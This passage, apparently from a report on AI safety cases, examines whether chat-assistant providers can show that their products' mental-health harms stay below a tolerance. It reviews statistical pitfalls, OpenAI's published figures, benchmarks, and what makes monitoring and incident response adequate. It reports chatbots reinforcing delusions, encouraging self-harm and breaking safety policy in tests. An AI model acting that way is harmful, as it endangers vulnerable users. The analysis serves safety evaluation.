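Real changes in the suicide rate are larger still. According to provisional figures in CNN's *Suicide deaths reached a record high in the US in 2022*, the rate rose by 10% in the two years to 2022. That meant thousands more deaths a year, and chatbots can hardly explain it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* puts the 2022 peak at 49,476 deaths, after which the number fell slightly. Newsday reported that deaths fell by roughly 500 in 2024 and that experts found it hard to say exactly why. They would have little chance of tracing a rise of 250 to chatbots. Even a 10% rise in users' risk would add about 2,500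 deaths, which is within the range of recent swings.

Steady totals can also hide opposite changes in different groups. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) found that the rate among women aged 75 and over rose from 4.6 to 5.1 per 100,000, while the rate among men of that age fell from 43.9 to 40.7.

Death rates depend on population estimates as well as on the number of deaths. In data from Ahmad and colleagues, the death rate from all causes among multiracial Americans fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, although the number of deaths rose slightly. They warn that a new way of estimating the population may have distorted such comparisons. Final figures also appear only about 11 months after the end of the year, and by then the provider may have replaced its model several times.

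### Errors that more data does not remove

A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but not the bias from comparing groups with different underlying risks. Suppose the assistant is harmless but attracts people whose suicide rate is already 3% higher than non-users'. A study with 1.1 billion people in each group would then find a 3% higher rate among users, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3% to 3.7%, even though the assistant caused none of the difference. To detect a true rise of 1%, researchers would have to match the two groups' underlying risks to well within 1%.

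Hammad and colleagues describe the same problem with antidepressants. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people with severe depression, who already have a higher risk of suicide, so the drugs can appear to cause suicides that the depression caused. Studies of chatbots may face this problem too. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

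Self-selection can also hide harm. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% of daily AI users had a household income of at least $100,000, compared with 18% of other people. If richer people are healthier, daily users could look healthy even if AI use harms them.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as income, but some adjustments remove part of the effect they are looking for. Hammad and colleagues explain that if a drug causes heart attacks by raising blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure distorts the estimate of the drug's effect. Loneliness poses this problem for studies of chatbots. It could be a reason for heavy use, a result of it, or both, so researchers would need to know which came first.

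When researchers misclassify illness at random in both groups, the difference between the groups usually looks smaller than it is. A provider that measures illness carelessly is therefore more likely to report finding no effect.

The comparison group may disappear as use becomes universal. Mills Rodrigo cites company figures of over 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and over 750 million active users for Google's Gemini. Someone who avoids one assistant may well use another, and the few people who use none will probably differ from everyone else in many ways.

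Researchers could create a comparison group by randomly choosing some users to stop for a while. Perlis and colleagues suggest considering this approach. Other researchers have used it to study social media and found very modest effects on mood. But a few weeks of abstinence may not undo the effects of years of use. The provider could more easily assign users at random to two versions of its assistant. This would remove self-selection and could show which version is worse, but both versions might be harmful.

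Finally, an assistant can affect people who never use it. Mills Rodrigo describes a man who became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and started cutting off members of his family. A study might count those relatives as non-users. If an assistant raised the risk of illness by 10% among users and 4% among non-users, comparing the two groups would show a rise of less than 6% and miss the harm to non-users.

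### Studies of chatbot use in 2025 and 2026

Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025, of whom 10% used AI at least daily. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression (95% interval 15% to 46%). Among people aged 45 to 64, the odds were 54% higher (24% to 92%).

Depression scores did not clearly rise as daily AI use got heavier. On a scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (0.55 to 1.62). People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than people who never used it (0.35 to 1.37). The intervals overlap so much that either group of users could be worse off. Perlis and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether AI use came before the symptoms. They say their results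 fit equally well with AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither.

This kind of survey is not nearly sensitive enough to test the outcome bound. Before adjustment, 32.0% of daily users reached the score at which doctors typically refer people for treatment, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. About 40% of the survey's weekly users were daily users. If the same figures applied to a billion weekly users, the difference would be about 24 million people, and the assistant would exceed its tolerance of 100,000 if it caused just half a per cent of that difference. The comparison is rough because the survey measured existing symptoms and the bound concerns new cases, but 24 million and 100,000 are too far apart for refinement to change the conclusion.

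Other surveys have similar limits. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is an alarming figure about what chatbots may say, but it does not show how many of the adolescents came to harm as a result. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people in Guangzhou for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, again at a single point in time.

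Randomised trials provide much better evidence of cause. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, assigned 977 university students to an AI support programme, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The AI programme reduced anxiety more than either alternative. However, a programme designed for psychological support may affect people differently from a general assistant, and the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. If a third of the students used the AI and none became seriously ill, the true rate of serious illness could still, by the rule of three, be nearly 1%, about 90 times the rate the outcome bound permits.

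A large collection of conversations can come from very few people. Mills Rodrigo describes research on delusions that analysed nearly 400,000 messages from only 19 people. The messages may reveal a lot about how delusions develop in conversation, but a sample of 19 is too small to show how often that happens among a billion people. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that individual case reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. In one such report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and called for population studies that follow people over time.

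The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependency-like use as documented in some subgroups but not yet quantified as a causal effect across a population. This evidence therefore cannot support a numerical bound on outcomes or show that the assistant exceeds one.

### Showing that a harm is below the tolerance

A provider can't show that a harm is small just by citing a study that found no significant effect. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Data from a small study rarely will, even if the harm is large. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, makes a similar point about studies that detect no harmful events. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

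Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to accept. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large and abandon the assumption only if the data contradict it. A full equivalence test does this in both directions, to show that the groups differ by less than the margin. For a harm, only the upper side matters, and researchers call the one-sided version a non-inferiority test. They can run it by checking whether the whole confidence interval lies below the margin.

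For an outcome bound, the margin is the tolerance. Consider two invented studies of the assistant, with a baseline of 1% and a tolerance of one added case per 10,000 users a year:

| People in each group | Added cases per 10,000 (95% interval) | Ordinary test | Test against the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2 (−10 to 14) | No effect found | Fails |
| 190 million | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | Harm found | Passes |

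The smaller study found no significant effect, but it does not rule out 1.4 million added cases among a billion users. The larger study found that the assistant makes people ill, but it puts the total between 10,000 and 50,000 cases, which is within the tolerance. Only the larger study supports the outcome bound. This test fits the safety-case default because a lack of data now counts against the provider.

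Equivalence testing also requires very large groups. If the assistant caused no harm, the provider would need about 12 million people in each group for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the harm was below the tolerance. If the assistant caused half the tolerated harm, the provider would need about 49 million in each group, because the gap between the true harm and the tolerance would be half as large. These figures assume an unbiased comparison. Equivalence testing accounts for chance but not for self-selection, which can make a harmful assistant pass or a harmless one fail.

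### What software engineers found about rare failures

Software engineers met a similar problem when they tried to show that aircraft computers were reliable enough. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. They doubted that anyone could show that a system met it.

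Littlewood and Strigini showed that when a program has run for some number of hours without failing, and testers have no other reason to trust it, it has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. To support an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would need to have already observed a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Prior confidence can make up for a shorter test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that confidence. Testers who run a program for a thousand hours can claim an even chance of a million only if they essentially believed that before the test.

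Even with many copies running at once, a very rare failure can take more than a century to observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 114,155 years on average to see one failure with ten copies running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but agrees that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

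Rarity alone is less of an obstacle for the chat assistant than for aircraft. If people use it for an hour a week, a tolerance of one added case per 10,000 users a year is about two cases per million hours, which is thousands of times more lenient than the aircraft requirement. A billion users would also use it for a billion hours every week. The difficulty is that the added cases look just like illnesses that would have occurred anyway. If each were as conspicuous as a plane crash, the provider could soon check whether it met the tolerance.

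The analogy is closer before release, when the provider has few users to observe. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) report in *Software safety* that testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per hour. Those rates are 50 to 500 times higher than the assistant's tolerance, so such testing would generally not show that the assistant meets it, even if testers could recognise every harm. Most of the evidence would have to come from public use, after any harm had begun.

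It also holds when the product or its users change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that tests predict reliability only if they resemble real use, and that results from one environment do not carry over to another. After a repair, testers need a long period without failures before they can be confident that it introduced no new fault. An AI provider that updates its model every few months faces the same problem, because a year of reassuring data may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

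Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a good development process could make up for the missing test data. Suppose a company has used the same method for n products and all of them were reliable enough. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product will be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this chance is about 92%, assuming the new product is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a record of good process can support only modest claims about a new product's reliability. An AI provider that turns to process evidence because it cannot measure outcomes would face the same limit, and it also may not know whether its earlier models were safe enough.

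## Can the safety figures AI providers publish stand in for harm?

A provider that cannot detect the illnesses its assistant causes can still estimate how many users seem distressed in conversations, how often the assistant replies as intended and how long people spend talking to it. A figure like this, used in place of the harm itself, is a *proxy measure*. The NRC's staff used one when they limited core damage instead of deaths. OpenAI has published many such figures for ChatGPT. They are decent evidence that newer versions handle difficult conversations better than older ones, but they don't show how many people become ill because of ChatGPT, since none of them comes from following users after a conversation ended.

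### What makes a proxy valid

Medical researchers often face the same choice. They may need years to learn whether a drug prevents deaths, but only weeks to learn whether it lowers blood pressure. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice published well-known criteria for deciding when a quick measure can replace the outcome that matters. Adapted to a chat assistant, they come to roughly this:

- The proxy responds to the system. It gets worse when the assistant gets worse, and it doesn't move when only something else has changed.
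- The proxy predicts the harm. When it is worse, more people become ill.
- The proxy carries the effect of a fix through to the harm. A change that improves the proxy also reduces illness, by an amount that someone could estimate in advance.

A measure that predicts harm well can still be useless for judging whether a fix works. The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The CAST researchers first looked for a drug that suppressed them in each patient. If they found one, they randomly assigned the patient to take either that drug or a placebo.

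For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drug died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs improved the proxy but more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats are partly a sign of damaged heart muscle, which the drugs did not repair, and the drugs could themselves cause dangerous rhythms.

A fix to a chat assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose a provider trains its assistant to give a helpline number whenever a user mentions suicide, and the share of replies that follow the provider's policy rises. If some users find these replies cold and stop mentioning suicide, the assistant has fewer chances to help them, but that share does not fall. Similarly, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to steer emotionally reliant users towards other people, which may well help them but could also distress the most attached.

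### OpenAI's October 2025 disclosure

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published its results on 27 October. The main source is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers three kinds of distress:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
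| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Acceptable replies on hard test cases, August model to October model | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, GPT-4o to October model | 39% | 52% | 42% |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

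To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what each kind of distress looks like and how the assistant should respond. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported the work. A reply in real use counts as "undesired" if it does not fully comply with these guides. For the hard tests, OpenAI gathered more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of distress and graded the replies automatically. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies, comparing the new model with earlier ones.

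OpenAI attached several caveats. The conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. The estimates may also change materially as OpenAI's methods and users change, and later measurements may not be comparable with these. Some users appear in more than one category, so adding the three percentages would count them more than once. OpenAI chose the hard test cases because they were likely to elicit bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

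### How many users show signs of distress

The percentages of weekly users measure a step near the start of the path to harm, the share of people who have a risky conversation. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied them to 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent and 1.2 million with heightened attachment.

These are people who seemed distressed while using ChatGPT, and many may have been distressed before they opened it. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years and asks for a helpline counts the same as someone whose thoughts began after weeks of conversation. The percentage could also rise because more people in crisis were turning to an assistant that helped them. It therefore isn't a reliable measure of how safe the assistant is.

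The reported rate can also change because the detector changes. Suppose 400 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the provider's system finds 320 of them and wrongly flags 400 other people, it will report 720 per million, or about 0.07%. If an improved system finds the same 320 but wrongly flags only 200 people, the reported rate will fall to about 0.05%, although nobody's health has changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. It gave no error rates for its detection, so outsiders cannot judge how far off the estimates might be.

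A weekly percentage also leaves the yearly total very uncertain. If 0.07% of a billion users showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, the number affected over a year could be anywhere from 700,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 36 million, if they were different people every week. The outcome bound covers a year, so the provider would need to know how much the weekly groups overlap.

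A low percentage can make a common experience look rare, as Meta's figures for Instagram show. Meta's main public safety measure, *prevalence*, is the estimated share of content views that are of content that breaks its rules. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06%. According to a lawsuit that dozens of American states filed in 2023, an internal Meta survey from the same period found that 28.3% of Instagram users had witnessed bullying there in the previous seven days.

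Both figures could be accurate. If 0.055% of views are of bullying, spread evenly, someone who sees 600 posts a week has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one case. Users may also see bullying in many posts that Meta's rules allow. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked on the survey as a consultant, told American senators in 2023 that Meta should judge its safety by what teenagers say they experience. Prevalence is useful for checking whether moderators are removing prohibited posts, but it is a poor guide to how many people have bad experiences on Instagram in a given week.

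OpenAI avoids part of this problem by publishing a share of users as well as a share of messages. But its taxonomies, like Meta's rules, determine what gets counted. The 0.15% leaves out a user who feels lonelier after months of pleasant conversations if none of them matches the description of unhealthy attachment. A survey could measure that loneliness directly, but it would not show whether ChatGPT caused it.

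### How often the assistant replies badly

The falls of 65% to 80% concern the next step, how often the assistant handles a risky conversation badly. They are the most relevant of OpenAI's figures because they come from real use, but they lack a starting rate. A 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 700,000 people a week each had one conversation showing signs of psychosis or mania, the assistant would handle 24,500 of them badly in the first case and 2,450 in the second.

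The failure rate on hard tests has no known relation to the missing failure rate in ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from the 91% score on difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, which covers more than helplines.

OpenAI's choice of test cases also makes the tests unreliable for measuring how much a model has improved. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. If two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts on which the old model failed, the old model scores 0% on them and the new one about 90%. OpenAI's selection was surely less extreme,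 and some of the gain must be real, but the choice of cases probably exaggerates it.

The results fit that suspicion, though not perfectly. On the hard tests, the failure rate fell by about 90% for psychosis and mania and about 95% for emotional reliance, compared with 65% and 80% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, where OpenAI already had tests, the falls were similar, at 61% on the tests and 65% in real use. The clinicians found smaller improvements of 39% to 52%, but they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5.

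Any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was undesirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Two people who each labelled half the replies undesirable at random would agree about 50% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable in this kind of work, but it limits how precisely anyone can state a failure rate.

A count of undesired replies also gives serious and minor failures the same weight. Suppose that of every 100 undesired replies, 90 leave out some recommended advice and ten affirm a dangerous delusion. A provider could eliminate 65 of the minor ones and report a 65% fall while leaving the harm almost unchanged. OpenAI has given no indication that this happened. Its headline figures cannot rule it out, but separate figures for the most serious failures would.

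The update may also have had effects outside these categories. In OpenAI's published results, the October model gave false answers to 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 49% for the August model. The change is small and may be unrelated to the mental health training, but it shows why a provider should measure more than the proxy it set out to improve.

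Still, real use, automated tests and clinicians' ratings each showed an improvement in all three kinds of conversation. A provider could reasonably cite this as evidence that the October model replied better to distressed users than its predecessors did.

### Test scores published in 2026

OpenAI has since reported further progress in long conversations, where its safeguards had been weaker. According to Digital Trends, which summarised a Wall Street Journal article of 10 October 2026, newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in roughly 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The violation rate therefore fell by more than nine-tenths, from 14% to roughly 1%.

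These are percentages of replies, and a long conversation gives the assistant many chances to fail. If each of 50 replies had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, about 40% of conversations would contain at least one violation. At 14%, nearly all would. Real violations probably cluster, so fewer conversations would be affected, but some users would receive several bad replies in a row. That may be worse for a person at risk of suicide than a single bad reply.

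Readers also can't safely compare the 99% with earlier scores. In 2025 OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on what sounds like a different set of long conversations, which it had picked because failures were likely. Unless OpenAI ran the same test both times, the difference in scores may come from the test rather than the model.

Crisis tests are also too narrow to cover harms such as flattery and dependence. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark meant to cover everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. It consists of 1,215 synthetic conversations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Two specialists independently wrote marking criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. The criteria give each behaviour between −10 and 10 points according to its clinical importance, which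 partly separates serious failures from minor ones.

MentalHealthBench does not supply the missing failure rate either. Emergencies make up 28.3% of its conversations, far more than in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that its mix of topics does not match the mix in ChatGPT. Diario TI also points out that OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose one of its own models to grade the replies and published the results. A provider could correct for the mix of topics by reporting a score for each kind of conversation and weighting it by how common that kind is in real use.

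An average score can be a poor measure of how a model handles a rare condition. *HealthBench*, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, contains 5,000 health conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 of them as concerning mental health. Of these, 26.8% were about postpartum depression and only 0.9%, or about three conversations, were about psychosis. A model could fail all three with hardly any effect on its overall score.

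The best comparison across developers comes from an outside group, the non-profit AI lab Transluce. In August 2026 it published results for 77 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. It ran more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users in crisis, using anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the simulations more realistic. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models.

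These results from Transluce, which did not build the models, support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved. But they are no closer to a real-world rate, because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases. Transluce could also test the older models only through the API, where they may have behaved differently from the versions in consumer apps.

Transluce's choice of behaviours helps show whether a proxy predicts harm. Its automated judges scored 14 behaviours, half of which have a clinically validated and well understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are exploratory, such as helping with fiction that may be about the user's own suicide. For the validated behaviours, a provider has good reason to think a lower rate is safer, but it would still need to know how often each one leads to illness or death.

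### How long teenagers spend on ChatGPT

OpenAI's first report on teenage use, published on 7 October 2026, covers an even earlier stage on the path to harm. It followed the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a version of ChatGPT that accounts get automatically if they appear to belong to under-18s. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* describes the report as early progress, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI pubblica dati positivi su ChatGPT for Teens* says the data cover about two months.

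Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without a break, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI contrasts this with the five hours a day they average on social media, Punto Informatico reports.

The average is reassuring about typical use but not about the heaviest users. If 98 teenagers use the assistant for ten minutes a day and two use it for four hours, the average is still under 15 minutes. If 50 million teenagers used ChatGPT, to take an invented figure, "fewer than 2%" could mean up to a million people. Time is also a weak proxy for harm, because a ten-minute conversation about suicide may matter more than three hours of revision.

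OpenAI also reported that more than 80% of teenagers with sessions over three hours had made at least one request related to learning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026). A teenager who asked one question about algebra and then spent three hours confiding in the assistant would count toward that figure.

The Straits Times reports that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. But many conversations end within any given five minutes anyway. If 45% of equally long conversations without a reminder also stopped that soon, the reminder would have very little effect. OpenAI could measure the effect by randomly withholding reminders from some conversations and comparing the two groups.

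None of these figures measures how the assistant treats a teenager in distress. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* disputes that ChatGPT's safeguards work as OpenAI promised.

### Which steps the published figures support

The published figures cover the four steps in the estimate of total harm very unevenly:

| Step | What providers or outside testers have published | What a bound would still need |
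|---|---|---|
| People who use the assistant | Over a billion weekly users of ChatGPT; average time for teenagers | Number of teenagers; more detail on the heaviest users |
| Share with a risky conversation | 0.07% to 0.15% of users a week for each kind of distress | Detection errors; number of different people over a year |
| Share handled badly | Falls of 65% to 80% in real use; scores on hard tests | The actual rate in real use, by severity |
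| Chance that a badly handled conversation causes illness | No rate | Follow-up of users, with a comparison group |

OpenAI could probably fill most of the gaps in the first three rows from data it already holds, which would give it a useful estimate of how many people receive bad replies in a crisis. It could not fill the last row from transcripts.

Some indirect evidence links bad replies to harm. GPT-4o did badly in Transluce's tests, and it also features in several reported deaths and at least 13 lawsuits, according to Digital Trends. But an enormous number of people used GPT-4o, so some of them would have died by suicide anyway, and cases involving newer models may not have become public yet. The pattern makes the link more plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how often bad replies lead to harm.

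A provider could test the link directly by randomly choosing some consenting users to get a new version a few months early and comparing their outcomes with those of the rest. Among users who show signs of suicidal planning, the required sample would be manageable. If 4% of them attempt suicide within three months and the new version would cut this to 3.6%, researchers would need about 37,000 of them on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 0.15% rate implies 1.5 million such users a week among a billion.

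This trial would leave some vulnerable people on a version the provider believes is worse, which is a serious objection. The provider would need independent ethical review and a rule for stopping early. But the doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide also had good reason to think they were helping, and it took a randomised trial to show they were wrong.

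## What would show that monitoring, detection and response are adequate?

A provider that cannot measure how many people its assistant makes ill can still claim that it would notice serious harm and correct it in time. To support this claim, it has to show six things:

| What the provider has to show | Evidence that would count | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Its monitoring covers the places where harm appears | A comparison with harms that came to light elsewhere, for example in clinics | A list of the topics it screens for |
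| The monitoring notices harm of a stated size | The share of planted test cases it flags; an estimate of what every channel misses | The number of reviewers |
| It does so within a stated time | The time from the start of a planted problem to the alarm | A description of the monitoring as "real-time" |
| Someone has the authority to act, and a trigger set in advance | Logs of past alarms and decisions; timed drills | A policy document |
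| The action works | Measurements before and after the fix, ideally with a comparison group | The number of accounts banned |
| Someone checks that it worked | Follow-up results, judged against a threshold chosen before the fix | A record that the fix reached users |

Any one of these can fail while the other five hold. For example, a provider might notice a problem within a day but argue about it for six months, or act at once but never learn that the fix had no effect.

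The right-hand column lists evidence of effort and intentions, which doesn't show that monitoring works. A policy document shows what managers want to happen, and a team of five hundred reviewers may be reading the wrong conversations. The number of banned accounts can rise because the provider is catching more misuse, because there is more misuse to catch, or because it is banning more innocent people. Banning also makes little sense as a response to distress, since losing an account does not make a suicidal user safer.

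Published guidance often recommends effort too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) advises providers to monitor a system for as long as it operates, combine automated alerts with human review, and aim to minimise the mean time to detection. A provider could follow this sensible advice and still take a year to notice a serious harm, because the advice sets no maximum detection time. The mean also includes only the problems the provider has found. If it finds six of ten problems after a week each and never finds the other four, its mean time to detection is one week.

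Outside assessors can make the same mistake. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers them a scoring guide. One of its top descriptions is a comprehensive system for responding to harm or turning off the model, with real-time automated alerts. A provider could earn that score with alerts that miss most of the harm. A more useful question in the guide is whether the provider has a process for evaluating its response plan across a variety of situations, because such a process would produce results that an assessor could inspect.

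### What the monitoring can see

Providers tend to monitor what they can measure. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes software that checks a chatbot's replies for eight psychological risk factors. The researchers chose these factors partly because they can be measured in single replies, and they do not claim the list is complete. Software that checks single replies could easily miss emotional dependence. The researchers also note that finding a behaviour does not show that it harms anyone.

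Voluntary reports also leave gaps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that some harms, such as self-harm connected with chatbots, are too diffuse, private or personal for people to report. For these harms, it recommends surveys and data from providers.

A provider could test its monitoring's coverage by starting from harms that other people found. Suppose clinicians treat 40 patients whose illness seems connected to the assistant, and the patients agree to let the provider look up their conversations. If the monitoring had flagged only 10 of the 40, the provider would know that its coverage has a serious gap, and it could read the other 30 patients' conversations to find out why the monitoring missed them.

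The smallest harm that monitoring can detect depends on how long the monitoring runs. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 normally contains a reply affirming a delusion, and an update doubles that rate. A provider that screens a million conversations a day would find about ten such replies a day before the update and about 20 after it. If the provider set its alarm to go off at 20 replies in a day, it would get a false alarm about once a year. After the update, the alarm would have a slightly better than even chance of going off each day, so the provider would usually notice the change within two days. If it screened only 100,000 conversations a day, it would need ten days to gather the same evidence.

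This assumes that the screening makes no mistakes, which is unrealistic at such volumes. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* points out that checking every reply with an expensive AI judge is inefficient when the behaviour is rare. The researchers also trained a cheaper classifier, but their tests on unfamiliar material showed its limitations. A cheap monitor may therefore be least reliable for new kinds of harm.

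The provider can measure the monitor's mistakes with planted test cases. Clinicians write conversations in which the assistant affirms a delusion, and a separate team adds them to the monitor's input without telling the staff who run the monitor. If the monitor flags all of 300 planted conversations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 1%. That limit applies only to conversations like the planted ones, not to harms that nobody thought to plant.

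The provider can estimate how many problems it has missed by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark one catch, release it and check how many fish in the next catch are marked. Suppose screening finds 25 separate problems in a year, and users and clinicians report ten, including five that screening also found. Screening therefore found half of the reported problems. If it also found half of all problems, there were 50 in total. Screening and reports together found 30, so both missed about 20, or 40% of the total.

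With so few problems, the estimate is very uncertain. If eight of the ten reported problems had overlapped instead of five, the same calculation would give only four problems missed by both channels. The channels are also unlikely to be fully independent. Both tend to catch dramatic problems and miss quiet ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed problems too low. A provider that calculates 40% should suspect that the true share of missed problems is higher.

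Some evidence suggests that monitoring may miss a large share of failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines failures that none of a system's monitors flags. Unless the monitors change, they will never detect such a failure, and people learn of it only when someone adds a new monitor, the harm becomes visible elsewhere or a person reviews the outputs directly. Of 36 public incidents in the paper's dataset, 53% had escaped both live monitoring and routine evaluation. This sample is small and includes only failures that became public, so it can't show what share any particular provider misses.

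### Who acts, and how fast

The process-adequacy statement specifies who decides and by when, but not the alert levels. The provider needs to set these before release, because managers who choose them after seeing the results can always pick a level slightly above the latest figure.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends recalibrating thresholds regularly and after major changes to the system. This is reasonable because normal rates shift as users and models change. But recalibration also lets managers raise a threshold that is about to be crossed, so an auditor would want to know who approved each threshold change, when and why.

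The trigger for an alarm also has to use the same measure as the tolerance. *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates that self-harm connected with chatbots is increasing, but that use is increasing considerably faster, so each use is becoming safer. An alarm based on harm per conversation would stay off while the number of people harmed kept growing. A provider that defines its tolerance as a number of cases needs an alarm based on total cases.

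Decision logs can show whether the head of user safety's authority is real. For each alarm, the log should record when it went off, who decided, what they decided and why, and when any fix took effect. Decisions not to act are especially informative. If 30 alarms all led to decisions to do nothing, either the alarms are too sensitive or nobody is willing to act on them. If the head of user safety has never withdrawn a model, nobody knows whether they could withdraw a popular one over the sales department's objections.

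Timed drills test everything from the alarm to the repair. Without telling the staff on duty, a separate team feeds the monitor simulated conversations from a version of the assistant that flatters users more than usual. The team then measures how long the staff take to notice, decide and restore the older version on test servers. Even if the staff met the deadline in all ten of ten drills, the 95% upper confidence limit on their chance of missing it would be about 26%. The decision is also much easier in a drill, because restoring an old model on a test server upsets no users and loses no revenue. Logs from real alarms don't have that weakness, but a provider may have few of them.

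### How much harm occurs before a fix

For a problem that the provider finds, the harm before correction is the rate of harm multiplied by the correction time. Suppose an update causes 200 cases of illness a week. The provider takes six and a half weeks to notice, three days to decide and fourteen days to get a fix to all users, or about nine weeks in total:

200 × 9 = 1,800 cases

Now suppose that 40% of such problems go unnoticed for a year. Each of these causes 200 × 52 = 10,400 cases, so the expected harm per problem is:

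(60% × 1,800) + (40% × 10,400) = 1,080 + 4,160 = 5,240 cases

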